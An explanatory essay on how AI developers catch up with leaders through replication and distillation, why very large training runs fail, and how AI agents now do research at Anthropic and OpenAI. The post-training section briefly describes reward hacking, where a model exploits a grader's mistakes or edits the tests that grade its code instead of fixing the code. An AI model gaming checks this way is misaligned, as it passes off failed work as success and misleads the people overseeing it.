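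Within seven months, a group led from the University of Washington had built its own version of AlphaFold 2, called RoseTTAFold. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists 32 authors, though Epoch AI calls the group a small team. Training took four weeks on 64 V100 chips, which would have cost about $130,000 at the $3 an hour Amazon charged per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half its estimate for AlphaFold 2.

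RoseTTAFold's predictions averaged 80.3% for similarity to the true shape, and AlphaFold 2's averaged 90.2%, on the proteins from the contest where DeepMind had shown its model. With twice the computing, RoseTTAFold might have closed some of that gap, but Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 also used its computing more efficiently. DeepMind published the missing details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

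## How much does a follower save by learning from the leaders?

A company trying to match today's best models can learn a lot from the leaders without paying for their research, although it can't download a finished recipe as someone rebuilding GPT-2 can.

Followers learn partly from papers. DeepSeek published both a more efficient form of attention and the reinforcement learning method behind R1, and Epoch AI notes that the big American developers read this literature too. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are more useful than papers because another company can build on them without paying for pretraining. Knowledge also spreads when researchers gossip and change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but the leaders can usually pay more. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared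 with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Sometimes competitors learn little more than that an idea works, which is partly how reasoning training spread.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full version in December. It published little about how it trained them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high school students, and o1 scored 79.2%. o1 was still ahead on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (75.7% to 71.5%) and well ahead on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (47.0% to 30.1%).

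Anthropic may have been faster. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that the company had a working version within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the gaps between announcements understate how far behind the followers were.

DeepSeek's method is fairly simple. It started from V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath DeepSeek-V3. At each training step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, and a program checked whether the final answers were right. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others in its group of 16:

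advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for each right answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict the scores, which takes more memory and computation.

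After 10,400 steps, the model's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training to produce R1.

Building R1 from V3 took DeepSeek 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is only about 5% of V3's reported cost, but R1 depends on V3's pretraining, and together they cost about $5.9 million. The $294,000 also excludes trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model and ideas that DeepSeek abandoned, such as scoring each step of the reasoning separately.

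The size of the base model mattered too. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. DeepSeek got large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A company that knew the method but had no large pretrained model would have had to train one or find one to download.

DeepSeek seems to have matched o1 with a tenth of the computing, but that difference is a poor measure of what it saved by copying o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little, so the comparison is mostly between the pretraining of V3 and that of GPT-4o. If methods improve threefold a year, the seven months between those two models account for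 a factor of about two. DeepSeek's own inventions probably explain part of the rest.

### How distillation works

A follower can also learn from the output of a leader's model. Researchers first defined distillation as training a student model to match all the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to possible next words. If the teacher gives one word 70%, another 20% and a third 10%, the student trains on all three numbers. An outside company usually sees only the finished text, so it trains on that, and most people now call this distillation too.

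DeepSeek used the second kind to make small reasoning models from R1:

1. It gave R1 a large set of questions and collected the reasoning and answers.
2. It filtered the results, leaving about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI puts these at roughly 4 billion tokens.
3. It took existing open-weight models, including several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen, and trained them to predict the examples one token at a time. The students went through the whole set two or three times.

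Epoch AI states in a footnote that the students also had access to R1's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary training on written samples. The difference matters because a rival could train on such samples with only a customer's access to R1.

The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench a set of programming tasks.

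| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
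| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse on science questions and programming. So a student can beat a far larger model on one kind of task without being as good in general.

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen with reinforcement learning and no teacher. After more than 10,000 steps, it did worse than the distilled version on every test, scoring about 26 points lower on AIME. DeepSeek didn't publish what this run cost, but R1-Zero took about as many steps, used a similar number of parameters for each token, and cost $202,000. For distillation, creating the examples cost $10,000 in chip time, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them would cost around $4,000 at the H100 prices used earlier. Distillation therefore produced a better model for perhaps a fifteenth of the money, but only because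 R1 already existed.

### Anthropic's accusation

DeepSeek was distilling its own model. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the companies got access through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

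Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and other account data, and that partners had seen the same activity in some cases. It did not publish the records, and its post includes no reply from the three companies. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as part of a wider dispute over what counts as standard industry practice. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a common technique, but complained that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic also had a political interest, because it used the case to argue for limits on chip sales to China.

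If the numbers are right, the three companies could have collected very different amounts of data. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. If its exchanges were the same length, DeepSeek would have collected only 1.5 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's 100 billion would cost $1.5 million, or about 1% of what it spent on development compute in a year.

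A developer can also train a model on a rival's answers by accident. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages it used to pretrain V3, though it says it didn't include them deliberately. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could be a sign of distillation or of AI-written text on the web.

### Can this make up for a tenth of the computing?

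In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that companies competing at that disadvantage probably couldn't close the whole gap.

A saving helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both can use the same method, a leader with ten times the computing power keeps that advantage. Epoch AI doesn't expect followers to invent better methods than the leaders, who have more chips for experiments and can hire the best researchers. It also thinks the leaders can copy followers, since they can read DeepSeek's papers and inspect its models.

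Distillation is more one-sided, because leaders can distil their own models into smaller ones but have no stronger model to learn from at the frontier. It is hard to measure how much distillation saves a follower. Epoch AI estimates that, on mathematics problems, models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models with at least hundreds of times as much pretraining compute, but that the saving on GPQA Diamond was only several-fold. For broader ability, it considered Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

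It guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several. If that factor were four, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had 40%. However, small student models lose some of the teacher's knowledge, and companies may tune distilled models to do well on particular tests. Lambert also argues that a model can't learn to reason across many kinds of task from a teacher alone, and that the follower has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

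The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai offers some support for this view, since both companies still pay for experiments even though they can learn from the leaders. But Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, and nobody knows how much more MiniMax and Z.ai would have spent without leaders to learn from.

### How far behind the followers are

The followers are still behind, so learning from the leaders hasn't made up for everything. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far behind they are, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) adds the most recent ones. Raschka counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

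| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models, judging furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
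| Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open-weight models generally lag by three months, so the followers are close behind but have not caught up. It also found that American companies had developed every frontier model since 2023.

By a rough calculation, a follower with the leaders' methods and a tenth of their computing should be about ten months behind. If the computing in frontier runs grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of three, the frontier gains the equivalent of 15 times as much computing each year, or ten times as much in about ten months. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a gap of only 2.5 to 5 times, so something must be saving the followers a factor of two to four. This fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation but doesn't prove that distillation is the cause. The tenfold gap is also in total budgets, which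 may be a poor guide to individual training runs.

The measured lags may also be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the true lag were eight months, the saving calculated above would shrink to a factor of about 1.6. But the private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can make the models look worse than they are.

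R1 may have been further behind o1 than its scores suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, open-weight models from mid-2026 that they consider capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

A follower can be close behind the leaders and still spend heavily on training. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot was catching up partly by training a larger model, and it had to pay for that itself.

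Plenty of computing power doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot, but its open-weight model was almost twice as far behind the leaders as Moonshot's.

### Imitation in other industries

Economists have measured how much imitators save in older industries. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first such study in 1981, and Mansfield describes it in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. It covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long.

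Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the figures are estimates by the company that invented the product. The savings also varied widely between products. For about half, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one in seven, imitation was no cheaper, often because the inventor had know-how from related products that its patents did not reveal and competitors could not easily get. McGrew describes something similar at OpenAI, where researchers had refinements that outsiders had yet to discover.

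Mansfield and colleagues counted the whole cost of bringing the imitation to market, including building factories and starting manufacturing and marketing. An imitator still has to pay for much of that, so it probably saved more than a third on the research itself. The closest equivalent in AI would include research, rehearsals and the final run. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its development compute in 2024. A follower facing the same costs would spend 65% as much as OpenAI if it had to repeat the final runs and about 60% of the other work.

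Some features of AI make imitation cheaper than in other industries. A chemical company can analyse a rival's product, but it must still work out how to manufacture it. An AI company can use the outputs of a rival's language model to train its own model to imitate it. If the rival releases the parameters, the company can copy the entire model for almost nothing.

But an AI model goes out of date much faster. In Mansfield's sample, 60% of the successful patented products had imitators within four years, and many of the originals were presumably still on sale by then. If a follower takes seven months to match an AI model, the leader may have already replaced it. The follower then has to start imitating again, so even a large saving on each model may not let it catch up.

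### Who pays for the research

The low price of a distilled model doesn't include the cost of its teacher. DeepSeek could make its 32-billion-parameter student for about $14,000 because it had already spent $5.9 million on the final training of V3 and R1, and Alibaba had paid to pretrain Qwen. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens from Claude, it paid somebody $1.5 million for access, which is far less than the almost $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

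The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a company may have little reason to develop an innovation if rivals can copy it for much less than it cost to develop. But Mansfield found that companies kept introducing products that others could copy for two thirds of the cost, mostly because they expected to make enough money even after imitators appeared. An AI leader has less time before imitators appear, perhaps four to seven months, but it can sell its model to millions of customers from the first day.

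The leaders benefit from other companies' research too. They can use DeepSeek's published methods for free, and Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models, though it doesn't know whether this is true.

Leaders can also make copying harder. Anthropic says it is building systems to detect distillation and looking for ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. More drastically, a leader could sell its best models only to selected customers, or not at all. It would lose revenue, but followers would have only weaker models to learn from. For example, competitors can't collect answers from the stronger models that Anthropic has kept to itself.

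## Why is the next, larger model hard to train when the method is known?

A company training the largest model yet can't learn from anyone who has already trained one that size, even if everyone knows the method. The fullest public account of such a run is the April 2025 discussion about GPT-4.5, in which OpenAI's engineers guessed that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations.

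The project started about two years before the discussion, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster of chips was coming. The goal was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. About a year before training, the team began running large rehearsals and studying whether each planned change would keep helping as the model grew. Six to nine months before the launch, researchers and systems engineers started fitting the model's design to the machines. They began the run with known problems unsolved because solving them all first would have taken too long.

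No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI spread the run over several. That was one reason it couldn't reuse GPT-4's software unchanged. Engineers also had to change how the software managed the run's state, which is the parameters and other information needed to resume after an interruption. The new hardware failed often early in the run, and less often once the engineers understood it. Amin Tootoonchian, the system architect, recalled that the team's tracker at one point showed an estimate of about two years for the run. The estimate fell as the team fixed problems.

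### Why failures multiply

In each step of a large pretraining run, the chips usually each do a share of the calculation, then combine their results and update the parameters before starting the next step. If one chip is slow, all the others wait, as OpenAI's Greg Steinbrecher explains in the podcast transcript *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (StationLM, 2026). If one fails, the whole job usually stops and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

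Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average, or every 43,800 hours. If failures are independent, the average time between failures in a cluster is 43,800 hours divided by the number of chips.

| Chips | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years |
| 8 | 7.5 months |
| 1,000 | 44 hours |
| 16,384 | 2.7 hours |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes |

An average of one interruption per chip every five years is realistic for a large training run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. That works out to one per chip every 5.8 years, from all causes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that chips use to communicate, cites an estimate for network links alone that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have its first link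 failure within half an hour.

Restarting also takes longer in a bigger cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The full recovery took up to 10 minutes, and the researchers expected a failure every 18 minutes. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

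On a job with about 32,000 chips, Meta had spent 95% to 97% of the time training. Tripling the cluster with the old restart method would therefore have increased useful work by only about 40%. The run of 94 million chip-hours, priced earlier at $187 million, would cost about $420 million if only 44% of the time were useful.

At the failure rate Meta measured on the smaller job, a cluster of 100,000 chips in servers of eight would have a failure about every 50 minutes, so the number of chips doesn't fully explain the 18 minutes. A larger cluster usually needs more layers of network equipment between its chips, which may account for some of the difference.

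Meta solved this by dividing the 98,000 chips into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue. Out of every 18 minutes, all training would stop for three, 11 groups would train for seven, and all 12 would train for eight. That raises the useful time to 80%.

The three-minute figure comes from one short test, and problems the engineers had not foreseen caused half of the delay. When all 98,000 chips paused together, a system that prevents sudden changes in electricity use added 45 seconds. A software bug added another 45. Meta had fixed the bug and had a solution for the power system, but the engineers were still waiting for 100,000 free chips to confirm the improvement.

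### Why small errors can spoil a run

Chips can also return wrong numbers without any error message, which is harder to notice than a crash. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training.

One wrong number can spread because the machines share their results. At the end of each step, the software averages the corrections that different machines compute for each parameter. Suppose 10,000 machines compute corrections of about 0.01, except for a faulty one that computes 10 million. The average is about 1,000, and every machine applies it. Developers usually cap the size of each update, but a cap doesn't stop a wrong number of ordinary size.

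Averaging also hides which machine caused the error. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped above 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues found the faulty machine by identifying the server that held those parameters. Numerical problems interrupted the 32,000-chip job 37 times, and the engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines. The investigations took from hours to days. To find such machines, the engineers repeated a training calculation and compared the results. They first had to turn off some fast methods of calculation that can give slightly different answers each time.

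The company's own code may also cause failures. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a month of failures in jobs with more than 2,000 chips. Of 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it shouldn't have, 41 came from the engineers' code and 21 from the hardware or its supporting software.

GPT-4.5's best-known bug was an error of this kind. OpenAI's engineers had several unexplained problems at once, with symptoms that looked unrelated, and they voted on the most likely cause. The correct answer, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in a function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that many AI developers use. OpenAI mostly used its own code for such calculations but relied on PyTorch's in a few unusual cases. According to the consultancy Timewell, the function used the wrong part of memory only on certain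 data. All the symptoms went away when an engineer found and corrected the faulty line.

The bug caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, so the team could easily have dismissed it. A small test run might never have revealed it. If each chip was equally likely to trigger the bug, a crash that happened every thousand steps on the full cluster would happen every 100,000 steps on a cluster a hundredth of the size.

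### What small tests miss

Developers would learn more from full-size trial runs, but these cost almost as much as the real run. To test whether their recovery method harmed the model, Salpekar and colleagues trained much smaller models on 256 chips. They admit it is questionable whether such results hold at full scale, but write that almost no company can afford to repeat full-scale experiments. Choosing settings on small models has worked well for them before.

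Small tests work less well for choosing the software that divides a model among the chips. Wan and colleagues report that methods chosen in small tests are often not the best for a large cluster, where communication takes up more of the time. ByteDance's engineers therefore keep changing the code while a model trains. Over ten days, they started one 1,000-chip job 28 times, partly because of faults and partly to make changes. Each change can introduce a bug, and if the job then fails, the engineers have to work out whether the new code or a machine caused the failure.

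A test can mislead developers even when the software works. To measure whether a model has learned something general, developers test it on text it has not seen in training. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI used its private code for this test and saw promising results while scaling up GPT-4.5, then realized partway through that some of the code had been copied from public sources. The model had memorized those parts from its training data, so the results overstated how well it had generalized.

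### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the model has nearly two trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token. Meta trained it on 32,000 chips and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics tests.

A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) summarizes the report and notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. In July the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. The teams had also stopped running new tests on it, according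 to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*. In the reply quoted in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a Meta spokesperson did not address the test results but said that the company would keep releasing leading open models and had not released everything it developed in the past.

The explanation for the failure comes from outside Meta. Patel and colleagues believe that several technical choices went wrong:

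- Behemoth used a form of attention that divides text into blocks to save memory. In most layers, the first word of a block had no access to earlier text, which made long chains of reasoning difficult. Meta apparently lacked the tests on long texts that would have revealed this.
- The model consists partly of specialised subnetworks called experts. Most developers have the software choose experts for each token, but Meta had it choose tokens for each expert, which keeps the chips evenly busy. Meta switched to the usual method partway through, and the resulting model was worse than one that had used it from the start.
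- Meta also switched to web pages from its own new crawler during the run, then had trouble cleaning them and removing duplicates on that scale.

They add that Meta's researchers disagreed about direction, and put some design choices into the model without testing them properly on smaller ones.

Cost doesn't seem to have been the obstacle for Behemoth. A comment on the forum page *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimates that its pretraining took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 30% more than Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed per chip that Meta reported, this would take about 36 million chip-hours and cost a little over $70 million at $2 per chip-hour. Behemoth is therefore weaker evidence than GPT-4.5 that size makes a model hard to train. Meta changed the network design, the data and the number of parameters together, and if the analysts are right, it had trouble with methods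 that other companies had already published or used. Some of the spending was still useful, because Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for its smaller Llama 4 models.

### What post-training adds

Meta described Behemoth's post-training as a significant challenge. It threw out 95% of its example answers and kept the harder ones, compared with throwing out about half for the smaller models. It also had to rebuild its reinforcement learning software for a model of this size.

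For reinforcement learning, a developer needs tasks, an environment where the model can attempt them, and a way to grade the attempts. For a programming task, the environment might be a copy of a software project in which the model can edit files and run the program. Someone has to build many such environments, and a model learns little from tasks that are too easy or too hard.

As a model improves, its developer has to keep finding harder problems to train it on. DeepSeek's method for R1 compares 16 attempts at each problem, so there is no difference to learn from when all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. This almost never happens with a problem the model solves half the time. But if the model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 attempts will be right 85% of the time (0.99^16), and most of the computing is wasted. The same is true of a problem it solves 1% of the time, because all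 16 attempts will usually be wrong. Meta removed problems that had stopped being useful as training went on.

Grading is simple in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. It is much harder for a business plan or a long piece of research. A developer can use another model as the grader, but the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. For that reason, DeepSeek avoided this kind of grader for R1's reasoning tasks. Programs can also be exploited if, for example, they grade code by running tests that the model can edit. The model might learn to change the tests instead of fixing the code.

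In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own training data, so a bad update changes its next attempts, which are then used for further updates. In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model does, so engineers can return to a checkpoint and use it again. The attempts in reinforcement learning also vary in length. If every chip waits for the longest one, many sit idle, but if training continues without it, some attempts will come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Meta's new software let generating attempts and training on them run separately, and together with other changes it made training about ten times as efficient as before.

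These difficulties limit how fast developers can expand post-training, even when they have the chips. Epoch AI thinks the time needed to build environments is one of the limits. These limits are part of the reason GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

### How hard runs become routine

Most of these problems get easier with practice. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, along with the logbook in which its engineers had recorded crashes, restarts and changes of settings. They used only about a thousand chips. According to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026), dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time. Developers have since done much better with far larger clusters:

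| Run | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | About 1,000 | 44% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| Meta, more recent job | About 32,000 | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, old restart method (estimate) | About 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, new restart method (estimate) | About 100,000 | 80% |

The two figures of 44% match by coincidence, but they illustrate how the difficulty returns at a larger scale. Meta learned to run tens of thousands of chips with little lost time, but the same methods stopped working well at 100,000.

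Network failures are another example. In the 2025 discussion, Tootoonchian said that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance, and that he wanted the network to handle its own failures without involving the training software. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that does this by dividing each transfer among hundreds of paths and dropping a path within microseconds if data goes missing. A single broken link could previously crash a run, but several can now fail briefly every minute with no measurable effect. OpenAI even restarted four large switches during a recent run without telling the team in charge of the run.

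OpenAI developed the system over two years with Microsoft and four chip companies, then published the specification for anyone to use. A company that builds a large cluster today can skip much of that work, though it still has to buy suitable equipment.

Developers also know roughly what a larger pretraining run will give them, whereas a company looking for a new method has no such forecast. The results of small runs fall on a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, that researchers can extend to larger runs. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small Transformers, each tenfold increase in computing cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 19%. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, called GPT-4.5 "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead* (Kantrowitz, 2025).

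But a scaling law only predicts the loss of a run that goes well. Engineers can't use it to detect a faulty summation function or to predict which new abilities will come with a lower loss. Some of GPT-4.5's abilities surprised OpenAI's team, and so did how differently the parts of its design behaved as the model grew.

A shortage of text could also make the forecast wrong. According to DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a developer with ten times the computing should make both the model and its training text about 3.2 times as large. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI's team no longer saw computing as the main limit on its best models, because good data had become scarcer. The engineers estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same things, and expected to reduce this through many small improvements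 of 10% or 20%.

### Is this training or research?

Wan and colleagues compare training a large model to a scientific experiment, and engineers investigate a fault much as scientists would, by proposing causes and testing them. But even a company that fully understands the Transformer and reasoning training may still have to do this work before a larger run succeeds. For the first company to reach a given size, the work should therefore count as part of the cost of training after a breakthrough.

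Companies that come later can reuse some of the work, much like research that somebody else has paid for. For example, they can read how Meta recovers from failures or use OpenAI's network design. But they have to find out for themselves which of their own machines produce wrong results and which line of their own code is faulty, so part of the cost recurs with every new cluster.

Getting a model to learn more from the same amount of text is still a research problem, because nobody yet has a method that comes close to how much people learn from it. If the next model depends on a large improvement in this, the company still needs a breakthrough.

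## What happens to the balance when AI does the research?

Leading developers now use AI models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. This lowers the cost of human labor, both in the search for new methods and in the training that follows, but the chips still cost money. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about how the company uses its Claude models, says this work requires "almost nothing in human time" but still has computing costs.

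The effect on the balance depends on whether a company uses AI to spend less on the search or to test more ideas. Suppose a company spends $200 million searching for a method and $100 million on a final run that uses it (invented figures again). If AI halved the cost of the search, the search and the run would cost the same. But if AI gave the company three times as many ideas and it tested them all at the old price per idea, the search would cost $600 million, six times as much as the run.

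### How much of the work Claude does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

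In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls an experiment there in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The experiment took place in 2025, with weaker models and less practised users.

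In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it had automated its research and development. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into categories and had Claude investigate how much AI contributed to each. A separate Claude model then graded the results on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reports that by August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. Outsiders should be cautious about the exact percentage because Claude models were grading the work of Claude models.

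AI-driven research used a smaller share of the computing, about 12% of the total for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to an Anthropic estimate reported by EconoTimes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 26%, because it measures chip-hours rather than tasks and Claude's role was growing quickly. One possible explanation for the gap is that Claude mostly led small experiments while people directed the large runs.

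### What OpenAI's agents cost

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every day its researchers worked, its coding agents (AI models that write and run code over many steps) ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days.

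Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a longer run doesn't necessarily produce more useful research. People had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

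The agents are expensive too. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. The latter is at least five times an early-career researcher's pay of about $350,000. The agents presumably cost OpenAI less than this, since customer prices include a profit, but they still use chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI also has to monitor the agents, which it estimates takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

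Some evidence suggests that researchers use the saving to run more tests. In August, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But its researchers also had more computing power, so Mink notes that it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

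### METR's estimate of the speedup

More code and more experiments matter only if the models improve faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether they were, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and conducting about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR.

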